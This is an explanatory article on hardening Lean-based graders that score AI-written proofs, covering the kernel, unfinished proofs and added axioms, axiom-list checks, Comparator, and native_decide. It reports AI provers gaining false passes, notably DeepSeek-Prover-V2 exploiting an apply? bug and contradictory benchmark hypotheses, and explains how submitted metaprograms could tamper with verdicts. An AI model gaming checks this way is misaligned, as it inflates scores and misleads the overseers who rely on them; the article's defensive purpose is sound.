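# Hardening proof-checking pipelines used to score AI submissions

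## How Lean turns a submission into a verdict

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language, verifying every step down to the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its main community library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

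AI developers use Lean to score their systems. The organiser of a benchmark supplies theorem statements without proofs, and an AI system writes the proofs. The grader, a program that includes Lean, runs Lean on each submitted file and returns pass or fail. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would often be impractical. The AI-written formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is 13 million lines long and, according to Hales, took 11 days to generate.

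Lean doesn't print a plain yes or no. In *Understanding output of Lean web interface*, Grechuk (2025) described giving one of his proofs to Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, and getting a Lean file about 30 hours later. He pasted it into Lean's web interface and got "No goal", followed by 36 messages that he thought might be hints. He asked on the Lean community's chat how to get a yes or no from this output and, if the code did compile, what else he would have to check before claiming the result. A grader has to answer both questions automatically for every file.

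### One theorem, from source text to stored file

Here is a small theorem, that the order of two natural numbers makes no difference to their sum:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by grind
```

Everything before `:=` is the name and the statement. What follows is a proof script, here a single tactic. A tactic is a command that runs code to build part of a proof, and `grind` is a general-purpose one that searches for a proof on its own. (It is among the tactics that Lean's suggestion feature offers for this same statement in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026).)

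The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator, a large part of Lean, then translates the tree into a small and very explicit core language. For example, `a + b` doesn't specify which of Lean's many additions applies, so the elaborator infers it from the types of `a` and `b` and writes it out in full in the core expression. The elaborator also expands macros, which are abbreviations that rewrite one piece of syntax into another.

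Lean also runs the tactic during elaboration. If `grind` succeeds, it produces a proof term, which is a fully explicit proof that requires no further search. A person could write a short proof term for this theorem by hand: `fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b`. This function takes any two numbers and returns a proof that adding them in either order gives the same result, by citing a theorem already in Lean's library. The term that `grind` builds may be longer, but this doesn't affect its validity.

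Functions can serve as proofs because Lean treats every statement as a type. In an ordinary programming language, a type is a class of values, such as the natural numbers, which include 3. When a type is a statement, its values are the proofs of that statement. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the type its author gave it, which a fairly small program can do mechanically.

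That program is the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing kernels, describes the procedure. The kernel receives the name, the statement and the proof term. It checks that the name is unused and that the statement is a proper type with no stray variables. Then it computes the type of the proof term for itself and compares the result with the statement. For `add_swap`, it looks up `Nat.add_comm` in the environment, Lean's record of all the definitions, theorems and axioms accepted so far. That theorem covers all pairs of numbers. Substituting `a` and `b` gives `a + b = b + a`, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

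Lean then adds `add_swap` to the environment, and later theorems can use it. Lean processes a file one command at a time, so all of this happens before it parses the next theorem. At the end of the file, Lean writes everything the file added to the environment into an .olean file, in the same layout the data has in memory. When another file imports this one, Lean loads the stored declarations, and the kernel does not check them again.

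### Which of these steps need trust

Only the kernel's check determines whether a proof is valid. Even if the parser or `grind` has bugs, the kernel would reject a faulty proof term because it would have the wrong type. This design follows what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, which allows complicated software to search for a proof as long as a small checker can examine the result. Lean's designers kept the kernel small by leaving the complex work to the elaborator, which, for instance, rewrites recursive definitions into a basic form so that the kernel needs no separate termination check. The kernel's check doesn't depend on where a proof term came from, which helps explain why Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, regard the design as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

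Lean's kernel checks the proof term against the statement that the elaborator produced, not the text that a person typed. If the elaborator mistranslated `a + b = b + a`, the kernel would check the proof against the mistranslated statement.

In *Is elaboration part of trusted code?*, Nowak (2025) asked the Lean community how much this should worry anyone. Henrik Böving replied that it doesn't matter how a proof elaborates as long as the theorem statement and the definitions elaborate correctly. A mistranslation of those is possible, he said, but it would have to type-check and also leave the theorem provable in the way the user expects, which he thought extremely unlikely. Michael Gehlke objected that many theorems mathematicians once believed have turned out to have subtle counterexamples. He argued that an elaborator error that slightly narrowed a type might exclude exactly those cases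 and let a flawed proof through. Aaron Liu answered that the author would very probably notice, because anyone proving something complicated in Lean keeps looking at the editor, which displays the elaborated goals.

Böving and Liu have the stronger argument when errors are accidental. They assume that errors are random with respect to what the author wants to prove, and that the author is watching the screen and wants to know about them. There is no such author when a grader runs an AI prover's file overnight. Worse, the file can change how Lean reads the text.

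### Compiling a file runs its author's code

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its users write new tactics and notation in Lean itself. Code that runs while Lean compiles a file is called a metaprogram. Any file can contain metaprograms, and new syntax takes effect from the next command onward. The code that implements commands can also perform arbitrary input and output, including reading and writing files. So when a grader compiles a submission in the ordinary way, it runs any metaprograms in it with the grader's permissions.

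Submitted code can endanger the machine, and because it runs in the same process as the kernel, it can also endanger the verdict. *A Look Under the Hood*, course notes from Brown University, states that the elaborator must submit each new declaration to the kernel, whatever else it does. Lean's developers are more guarded in *The Lean Language Reference*. They say that the regular routes into the environment pass through the kernel, but they also describe Lean as very open and flexible, and they provide a separate tool to guard against metaprograms that go out of their way to add unchecked values. Their August 2026 release notes describe a malicious metaprogram in the same process as "already known to be unsafe". In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas disagree about how likely an AI system is to defeat Lean's checks, and have bet $256 on it, but they agree that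 nobody originally designed Lean as a barrier against malicious agents.

For most of Lean's history this mattered little, because an author gains nothing by tricking a personal proof assistant. But developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check and makes similar outputs more likely. The check can't distinguish a false pass from a proof, so both receive the same reward. A shortcut that the prover stumbles on once will therefore become more frequent, even if the prover has no intention to deceive. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from Lean's creator, predicts that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) makes the same prediction and cites a case in which at least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2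 depended on a bug in Lean, since repaired, that let a tactic report success without an ordinary kernel check.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies proofs by the protection a checker needs against them. A proof attempt is honest if its goal is to create a valid proof, even if the author makes mistakes or the tactics have bugs. Code is not honest if its only evident purpose is to get around the system, such as by using a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. Code is malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

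The developers then place all unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class. Many AI-written proofs are good, but the rule makes sense because the person checking a file can't tell in advance whether it is malicious and should pick a check that works either way.

The same page sets out an escalating series of checks:

| Check | What happens | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Lean elaborates the statement, and the kernel accepts a proof of it | An author's slips: an unfinished goal, a placeholder in this proof, a buggy tactic |
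| Printed axioms | Lean lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems | Gaps and added assumptions elsewhere in the development |
| Replay with lean4checker | A separate tool sends the declarations stored in the .olean files through the kernel again | Bugs in Lean's handling of the kernel's state, and metaprograms that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator with external checkers | A tool builds the file in a sandbox, exports the proof, compares the statement with the organiser's trusted copy and runs several kernels | An author who attacks the statement, the machine or a single kernel |

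Each check in the table also provides the protection of those above it. The editor's check marks give about as much assurance as "No goal" could give Grechuk, and they appear even when a theorem depends on an unfinished lemma. Printing the axioms exposes the unfinished lemma, but is reliable only if whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest. Replay protects against some dishonesty, but not against a metaprogram that has changed what the statement means or taken over the computer.

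The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives two different thresholds for using Comparator. One passage reserves it for high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and unaligned AI, but the introduction recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. The introduction's recommendation is recent and did not appear in the edition for Lean 4.31.0. Together with the rule about unreviewed AI proofs, it means that a grader for AI submissions should use Comparator by default, even if the benchmark's stakes are modest.

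### What "proof checked" has to mean

A benchmark report that calls a proof "checked" makes several claims at once, and each of them can be false while the others are true. For `add_swap` they would be these:

- **Nothing is left unproved.** The proof might cite a helper lemma whose own proof is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- **Nothing is assumed.** The file might declare the helper lemma as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are the usual exception.
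- **The theorem is the one the organiser set.** Earlier lines of the file might give `+` or `=` a new meaning, so that the statement looks the same on the page and has become trivial.
- **The checker ran untampered.** Code that ran during compilation might have put `add_swap` into the environment unchecked, or altered the output from which the grader takes its result.
- **The checker is sound.** The kernel might contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

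Even a kernel with no bugs will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, because it doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one. In practice, a grader that checks axioms must also check for tampering. If the process that printed the axiom list had already run hostile code, that code could have altered the list, so a list showing only permitted axioms would be very little evidence that the proof used no others.

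The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. Even for an honest proof, it is larger than people tend to assume. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, one of the founders of Mathlib, that includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the elaborator's translation of the user's input, and the hardware, firmware and operating system. The list omits tactics, but according to the guide, this is justified only if someone exports the proof in a plain format for a checker outside Lean. Without the export, the trusted base also includes the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the program used to build the proof.

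With Comparator and several kernels the trusted base changes shape. Lean's developers list what remains:

- the soundness of Lean's logic;
- Comparator's own code;
- the sandbox;
- the absence of any bug that affects all the kernels at once;
- the organiser's statement of the theorem, which must be free of human error and misleading presentation;
- correct use of Comparator, according to its requirements.

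Nothing on this list is the submitter's work, so a false pass now requires a fault in the logic, in the checking software or in something the organiser wrote or set up. The organiser's statement is the difficult one to check, because more checking software cannot establish that a formal statement matches what its author meant.

### The kernel's place in an evaluation

The account of a benchmark that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give starts well before Lean does. They break an evaluation into five steps:

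1. Someone chooses an informal problem, such as an olympiad question or a textbook exercise.
2. A person or a language model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. An AI prover receives the statement and produces a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof against the statement.
5. The evaluation code turns the passes and failures into a reported score.

The kernel acts only at step 4. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it the trust boundary, since everything before and after it needs validation by other means. They find most defects in the translation at step 2, where a missing hypothesis or a wrong type of number can change the problem. Loopholes in the checking and scoring occur at steps 4 and 5. Other faults accumulate over time, as Lean and Mathlib change while a benchmark's statements stay the same.

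They also slightly overstate the kernel's reliability when they write that it provides mathematical certainty that the proof establishes the formal statement. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, published two months after their paper, list several fixes for soundness bugs in the official kernel. Some of those bugs could be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram in the same process. Others could still be exploited after export, so they also affected Comparator users who did not run an external checker as well.

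Errors at the other steps can still change a score even when the kernel works perfectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems with overlaps counted separately. They got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical confirmation of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. They then corrected 20 of the problems with confirmed defects by hand. Two AI provers solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to prove. On the corrected versions, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Because these problems were chosen for their defects, the results don't show how far off a typical score is, but they do show that impossible problems lower it. Statements weaker than the original problem raise it. When the researchers tested provers on the benchmark ProofNet and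 on a version in which people had repaired such weakened statements, pass rates were lower on the repaired version.

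## Unfinished proofs and added axioms

A Lean file can compile without errors even though it doesn't prove its theorem. The usual reason is the placeholder `sorry`, whose tactic form has the synonym `admit`. Lean translates both into `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves any statement, including a false one. The kernel accepts the result because a term built from `sorryAx` has the type that the statement requires. Lean also inserts `sorryAx` when a proof contains an error, so that it can continue with the rest of the file.

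A submitter can declare the missing fact as a new axiom, with the same effect as leaving the proof unfinished, so a grader has to look for both. It can search the text for banned words, read the compiler's warnings, or have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

### Three detectors on one file

Suppose a submission has two files. `Helper.lean` contains one unfinished theorem:

```
theorem helper (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry
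```

`Submission.lean` imports it and states the same fact four times:

```
import Helper

axiom gap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a

theorem by_admit  (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by admit
theorem by_axiom  (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := gap a b
theorem by_import (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := helper a b
theorem by_proof  (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b -- no sorry
```

Only `by_proof` is a real proof. The detectors give these results for `Submission.lean`:

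| Theorem | Text search for "sorry" | Compiler warnings | Axiom list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by_admit` | No match | Uses `sorry` | `sorryAx` |
| `by_axiom` | No match | None | `gap` |
| `by_import` | No match | None | `sorryAx` |
| `by_proof` | Match, in the comment | None | Standard axioms at most |

The text search gets all four wrong. Also banning `admit` and `axiom` would catch `by_admit` and `by_axiom` but cause more false alarms, since these words also occur in comments and names. No list of words would catch `by_import`, because its gap is in another file. A file can also define new syntax that expands to `sorry`. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) mentions AI developers who were surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably because their training had collapsed after a model found one.

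Lean's warning is more reliable, but Lean checks for `sorryAx` only in the proof it has just elaborated and doesn't follow that proof's references. Lean printed a warning for `helper` when it compiled `Helper.lean`, but a grader that reads only the messages for `Submission.lean` misses it. `by_axiom` produces no warning because declaring an axiom is legitimate in Lean. In *Alias for sorry* (Dvořák, 2022), a thread on the Lean community's chat, Kyle Miller called `sorry` "noisy" and said he knew of no way to make new axioms cause warnings.

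The axiom list is right in all four cases.

### How to read an axiom list

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. (Rocq, another proof assistant, has a similar command called Print Assumptions.) Lean looks up the theorem in the environment and searches its statement and proof term for the theorems, definitions and axioms they mention. It then searches each of those in the same way until it finds nothing new, and lists every axiom it found. For `by_import`, the search goes from `by_import` to `helper` to `sorryAx`.

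Lean's documentation lists seven standard axioms, but only three of them are part of ordinary mathematics:

- `propext` asserts that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one, without saying which. Together with the other two axioms it yields the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false.
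- `Quot.sound` is about treating related things as one. If a relation holds between `a` and `b`, then `a` and `b` become equal in the quotient by that relation. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour.

A proof may use all, some or none of these axioms, but any other name needs an explanation. According to the Lean Language Reference, `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished, and an unfamiliar name means that somebody declared an axiom, so the theorem holds only if that axiom does. The other possibility is an axiom for native evaluation, which means that Lean relied on the result of compiled code.

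Lean may also report the theorem as unknown instead of printing a list of axioms. A script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` will treat this as a pass. In the discussion of DeepSeek's prover described below, Jason Rute proposed a stricter definition, under which a theorem passes only if Lean prints its axioms, which shows that the theorem exists, and all of them are among the three standard axioms.

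A grader can apply this rule with an allowlist. The AI company Axiom runs a Lean checking service called AXLE, and its *verify_proof* documentation describes a tool that accepts only the three standard axioms by default. Users can loosen the rule by naming helper theorems that may stay unfinished, but the tool then also misses forbidden axioms inside those theorems. They can also allow axioms whose names match a pattern. The documentation advises against this for untrusted code, since a submitter could give a malicious axiom a matching name. AXLE's simpler `check` tool is not a substitute, because a 2026 update made it report `sorry` and added axioms as warnings instead of errors (Axiom, 2026), so a grader that looks only for errors would accept both.

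### The `apply?` case

At the end of April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two versions, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek claimed 49 solved problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the undergraduate Putnam competition, far above the previous record. Lean users discussed the release in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), another thread on the community's chat. Wang Jingting had tried the small model and liked it, but pointed out that both sample proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance.

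The `apply?` tactic helps people working in an editor by searching the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal and printing them as suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry`, so the user doesn't get an error about a goal they are still working on. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, in which this warning could disappear. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a three-line example, and the later audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues gives much the same account of the cause:

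1. `apply?` filled the gap with a synthetic `sorry`, the kind that Lean normally inserts where it has already reported an error. In this case it had reported none.
2. The proof also contained a mismatch of universe levels. (Lean sorts its types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes.) Because of this error, the elaborator stopped before it sent the theorem to the kernel.
3. The synthetic `sorry` suppressed the messages that followed, so Lean printed neither the universe error nor the usual warning.

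Lean therefore finished without errors but produced no theorem. DeepSeek's grader apparently counted the absence of errors as success, and it did not check that the theorem existed. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said in Jiang's thread that that version's checking program relied on warning messages and that the new version should use the same mechanism.

Users found three affected proofs. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-level problems, and the other two were the PutnamBench samples from the appendix, both by the 7B model. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have run. Building the files with Lean's standard build tool would have shown nothing wrong. Replay with lean4checker alone would not have helped, because it rechecks the theorems in the stored file and the affected theorem was never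 there. `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem, but only by failing to find the theorem. Two programs that compare a submission with a reference copy of the theorem gave the clearest results. Rob Lewis's coursework autograder and SafeVerify, by the user GasStationManager, both reported that the miniF2F theorem was missing from the submission.

Accounts of the affected versions differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the bug affected versions before 4.20.0, the release in which Lean's developers fixed it. In Jiang's thread, RexWang reported that the proof passed silently only up to version 4.12.0, and the autograder found an ordinary `sorry` in the same proof under 4.15.0. The lower version number matters more for a grader because later versions showed the usual warning again. The version of Lean that DeepSeek used was about ten months old when the prover came out.

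It is unclear whether the prover learned to exploit the bug or hit it by chance three times. Thomas Zhu at first thought that much of it was coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the 7B model had introduced a function about infinite cardinal numbers "completely out of the blue" in a problem about finite matrices, and that this function caused the universe error. DeepSeek's paper had presented the model's use of the function as a newly discovered skill. Rute wondered why a prover that could "solve" anything this way didn't always do so. Leni Aniva guessed that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant. That seems plausible, but nobody outside DeepSeek could see the training runs.

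The effect on the published scores was small. RexWang found that all but one of the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released passed the axiom check. The one that failed was in the validation half, so the headline result of 88.9% on the test half was unaffected. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the 49 proofs DeepSeek sent him, and all passed. He still lowered the score to 47 because two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much too easy.

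DeepSeek later revised its paper and acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but said the behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs. GasStationManager was not convinced. The revised collection of miniF2F solutions no longer contained the bad proof, and one algebra entry in the 671B model's table of solved problems had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This suggests that the 671B model had produced the bad miniF2F proof.

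### Who should collect the axioms

While looking into these proofs, Zhu found an unrelated bug in `#print axioms`. In Lean 4.19.0, a certain error could leave a theorem in Lean's general environment but not in the kernel's copy. The command skipped theorems missing from the kernel's copy, so it reported that the theorem depended on no axioms even though its proof was a `sorry`. Lean printed an error message about the theorem, so a grader that also checked for errors would have rejected the file.

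Two months earlier, *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025) had described another false report. A proof by native evaluation could rely on a custom axiom that did not appear in the list of axioms. The list did include the axiom for native evaluation, so a grader that allowed only the three standard axioms would still have rejected the proof.

Rute concluded that graders should not rely on `#print axioms` for a final verdict. He called it user-interface code that might have bugs, and a Mathlib maintainer had told him it was a convenience command. He wanted Lean's developers to provide an official program that reads exported proofs, traces the axioms itself and compares each theorem with a reference statement. He argued that if this program passed a proof that used a forbidden axiom, the developers should treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug.

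Mario Carneiro thought it a mistake to discourage people from using the axiom collector behind `#print axioms`. As far as he understood, it reports axioms correctly if the kernel built the environment it searches. SafeVerify meets this condition by replaying the submission's stored declarations through the kernel and collecting the axioms from the result. Zhu had pointed out in *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025) that SafeVerify used this same collector, which he had just seen fail. He later agreed that the bug didn't invalidate SafeVerify, because the faulty theorem would not have passed the kernel. By then Lean also had a fix for the collector.

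Carneiro's answer is persuasive on the search itself, which is simple. In the 4.19.0 case the search went wrong because of the environment it worked on. A replay removes that problem and also keeps the submitter's code from interfering with the search. Rute's broader demand still applies, because somebody has to maintain the separate program and define what it guarantees. Carneiro himself soon found that SafeVerify trusted whatever the submission imported, so if a submitter could supply several files, the program would check only the main one. GasStationManager replied that his service accepted only single files, which it compiled against a fixed library, and that a version for several files would have to replay the submitter's imports too.

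### Whether Comparator would have caught the bug

Comparator is now the Lean community's version of such a program. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it, but say it does not address the `apply?` bug because that bug operated below the tactic layer.

Comparator's design suggests that it would have rejected the miniF2F proof. Regardless of the messages Lean prints, Comparator looks in the exported submission for a theorem that matches the organiser's. With Lean 4.9.0, the export would have contained no such theorem. In later versions, the theorem reached the environment with a `sorry` in it, so the axiom check would have rejected it. This is an inference, because Comparator came out after the incident, but SafeVerify and the autograder make the same comparison with a reference, and both rejected the proof.

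The remark is true in a narrower sense, because Comparator doesn't repair Lean and can't help a developer who runs it only on the final results. If the grader used in training still relies on compiler messages, training will reward the prover for false passes long before anyone runs Comparator. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore advise using the strictest available check for the reward itself. GasStationManager gave AI labs the same advice in Rute's thread, saying that a strict check slows training down but is better than trying to fix the prover after training has used the computing power.

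### Axioms in the benchmark's own files

Benchmarks, like submissions, can contain added axioms. DeepSeek released ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, with the prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 added axioms in it, half of the mechanically confirmed defects in their audit. In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), another thread on the community's chat, Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems contained axioms. The two figures are compatible because some problems have more than one.

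In Meiburg's example, T is an additive function from pairs of integers to integers. The task is to prove that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y, given that T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declares T as a variable and then states the two given values as axioms. But in Lean, an axiom about a variable applies to every possible value of that variable. The first axiom therefore means that every additive function takes (1, 0) to 3, including the zero function. Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from it in one line, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction.

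The repair is to make the given values hypotheses of the theorem, so that they apply only to the T in question:

```
theorem T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (h₁ : T (1, 0) = 3) (h₂ : T (0, 1) = -5) (x y : ℤ) :
    T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := by sorry
```

Some of the axioms seem to have come from multi-part problems. Zhu noticed that where part (b) builds on part (a), the file for (b) states (a) as an axiom. Stating (a) as a hypothesis would also have worked.

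The audit classifies these axioms as "unsound", which is too strong, because one of its own examples states that if a > −1 then −a/(1 + a) > −1, which is true for real numbers. Not all 199 findings are therefore contradictions. But even a true axiom can spoil a problem by giving away part of the proof, and a false one makes the problem trivial. Rute thought that DeepSeek's prover might have raised its score by "solving" some of the contradictory problems, but he didn't have the solutions to check.

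The evidence about CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, is less clear. Rute wrote in May 2025 that some of its problems used axioms, and he gave this as a legitimate reason for a checker to track axioms instead of banning them all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found no axioms in the release they audited. The maintainers may have removed them, or the audit may have missed them, since its checker counts only axioms that assert a proposition and not, for example, those that introduce a number.

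A grader that permits only the three standard axioms will reject an honest solution that uses an axiom declared in the problem file. AXLE has an option that lets a proof use any such axiom, as long as the submission repeats it exactly. Axiom's documentation gives the example of a problem that declares 1 = 2 as an axiom and a proof of 1 = 2 that cites it. This is the intended behaviour, but it makes the verdict only as reliable as the organiser's axioms.

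Even a problem file without a single `axiom` may let a prover cite the target theorem itself as an unproved fact. Benchmark authors usually write the statement and put `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean adds the theorem to the environment under its name, so if the submission is compiled on top of this file, the prover can "prove" the target by citing it, as in `by_import`. The compiler prints no warning for the new theorem, but its axiom list includes `sorryAx`.

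Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks replace `sorry` with `proof_wanted`:

```
proof_wanted add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
```

Lean checks that a `proof_wanted` statement makes sense but doesn't add it to the environment, so other proofs can't cite it. `proof_wanted` is also credited with preventing native evaluation, because Lean never constructs a proof term, but this is true only of the problem file. The prover still has to submit an ordinary theorem with an ordinary proof, and the grader still has to check that proof for forbidden axioms.

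There is also a practical conflict. SafeVerify and AXLE's `verify_proof` expect a reference theorem that ends in `sorry`, and they compare the submission with it. `proof_wanted` leaves no theorem in the environment for them to compare. Carneiro, who also disliked the use of `sorry` for targets, suggested in Rute's thread that the organiser define the target as a proposition:

```
def AddSwap : Prop := ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a
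```

This names the statement without claiming that it is true, and the kernel can check whether the submitted theorem proves it. Rute objected that the approach becomes awkward when the solver must also supply a definition, such as the answer to a competition problem. It is simpler to keep the `sorry` in a reference file that the submission can't import. For a benchmark that only publishes its statements, `proof_wanted` is the safer default.

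### A policy for axioms

These cases support a fairly short set of rules for a grader:

- Require the named theorem to be present in the compiled output. A missing theorem is a failure, whatever messages Lean printed.
- Permit `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and reject every other axiom that the theorem depends on. Match full names, not patterns, and make sure that the three axioms come from the organiser's copy of Lean.
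- Collect the axioms in a separate program after a replay that includes any files the submitter wrote. Text searches and compiler warnings can reject bad files early, but they should never decide a pass.
- Keep axioms out of the problem files and write given facts as hypotheses.
- Allow no unfinished helper theorems in a scored run, even if they were useful during development.

The rule about hypotheses makes an axiom list cleaner but doesn't guarantee that the assumptions make sense. An early version of CombiBench included an olympiad problem about an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The formal statement required that no number smaller than N be a period. In Lean's library zero counts as a period, since shifting a word by zero places changes nothing, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. DeepSeek's revised paper included a proof by its prover that exploited this contradiction.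 Such a proof needs no `sorry` or added axiom and would satisfy every rule above. The corrected statement counts only positive periods.

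## The dispute over native_decide

A grader that permits only the three standard axioms rejects every proof by `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the answer to the logic as an axiom. Many such proofs are correct. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) reported that 11 of the miniF2F solutions published for the AI prover Kimina-Prover used the tactic. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) reported that by December 2025 it had also appeared in proofs by Aristotle and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and described most of these uses as benign. Lean users have argued since at least 2022 over whether to accept proofs that use the tactic.

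### One statement, three evaluations

These theorems all state that the square of any natural number below 10 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4:

```
theorem by_decide : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 < 2 := by decide
theorem by_kernel : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 < 2 := by decide +kernel
theorem by_native : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 < 2 := by native_decide
```

The statement is decidable, which means Lean has a procedure that computes a proof of either the statement or its negation. Lean assembles this procedure from library parts, including one that compares two numbers and another that checks every number below a bound. The three tactics use the same procedure but run it differently, as The Lean Language Reference explains.

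With `decide`, the elaborator runs the procedure by reduction, replacing names with their definitions and simplifying until only the answer is left. The kernel then repeats the reduction when it checks the proof. `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's run, so the reduction happens only once, and the kernel can unfold definitions that the elaborator would not. With `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, Lean compiles the procedure and runs the code. If the answer is true, Lean adds an axiom to that effect, and the kernel accepts the theorem because of the axiom.

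| Theorem | What computes the answer | Added to the trusted base | Extra axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by_decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | Nothing | None |
| `by_kernel` | The kernel | Nothing | None |
| `by_native` | Compiled code | Lean's compiler, interpreter and runtime, and every replacement function the code uses | One for this computation |

The difference in speed hardly matters for ten numbers, but Henrik Böving said in GasStationManager's December thread that native execution can be several orders of magnitude faster than reduction for large computations, while running exactly the same code. *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates*, a page in the manual for the benchmarking tool lean-bench, also lists kernel reduction among the slower ways to evaluate Lean code.

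The kernel does have some shortcuts, such as handing arithmetic on natural numbers to GMP, a widely used library for large integers. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Mario Carneiro said that a copy of the natural numbers under another name would be extremely slow, because the kernel would have to count in ones.

Native evaluation isn't always fast either, because the procedure it runs can be the bottleneck. *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems* (Clune, 2025) describes using it to prove that shifting any number below 2^15 right by 15 binary places gives zero. This took longer than Clune expected, and the same problem with 20 in place of 15 caused a stack overflow, although an ordinary loop over those million or so numbers finished very quickly. He suspected that the library procedure for bounded ranges was the cause. A substitute he wrote, which also relied on native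 evaluation, handled both cases with minimal delay.

The replacement functions are the most contentious item in the table. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number. This definition suits proofs but would make programs very slow, so compiled code uses fast arithmetic instead. Library authors can make similar substitutions with two attributes. `implemented_by` makes the compiler use another Lean function, and `extern` makes it use code from outside Lean, such as C. Neither requires a proof that the substitute agrees with the definition. A third attribute, `csimp`, does require one, but that proof may itself depend on an added axiom. If a substitute disagrees with its definition, native evaluation can prove one answer and the kernel another, which is a contradiction.

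### The record in the axiom list

Lean's `#print axioms` command did not always report that a proof used native evaluation. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) gave a proof of a contradiction for which the command listed no axioms. The proof used a function that read a random byte, so two evaluations of the same expression could disagree, and the proof compiled about one time in four. Lean's developers fixed the reporting by making native evaluation depend on a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. An early version of this axiom asserted `False`, which would have let anyone prove anything. After Carneiro objected, Kim Morrison, one of the developers, changed it to assert `True`, so that it served only as a label.

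Up to Lean 4.28.0, a native proof normally listed two axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The kernel called the compiled code, which returned true or false, and `Lean.ofReduceBool` turned this result into an equation that the proof could use. `Lean.trustCompiler` showed that compiled code was involved. According to release notes in The Lean Language Reference, a bug in the axiom collector, since fixed, could leave `Lean.trustCompiler` off the list. A grader that searched only for that name could therefore miss a native proof.

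Permitting `Lean.trustCompiler` by mistake is harmless if the check still forbids `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, asked about this setting in Mathlib's daily run of nanoda, an independently written kernel, and noted that the check would still catch native proofs because it did not permit `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

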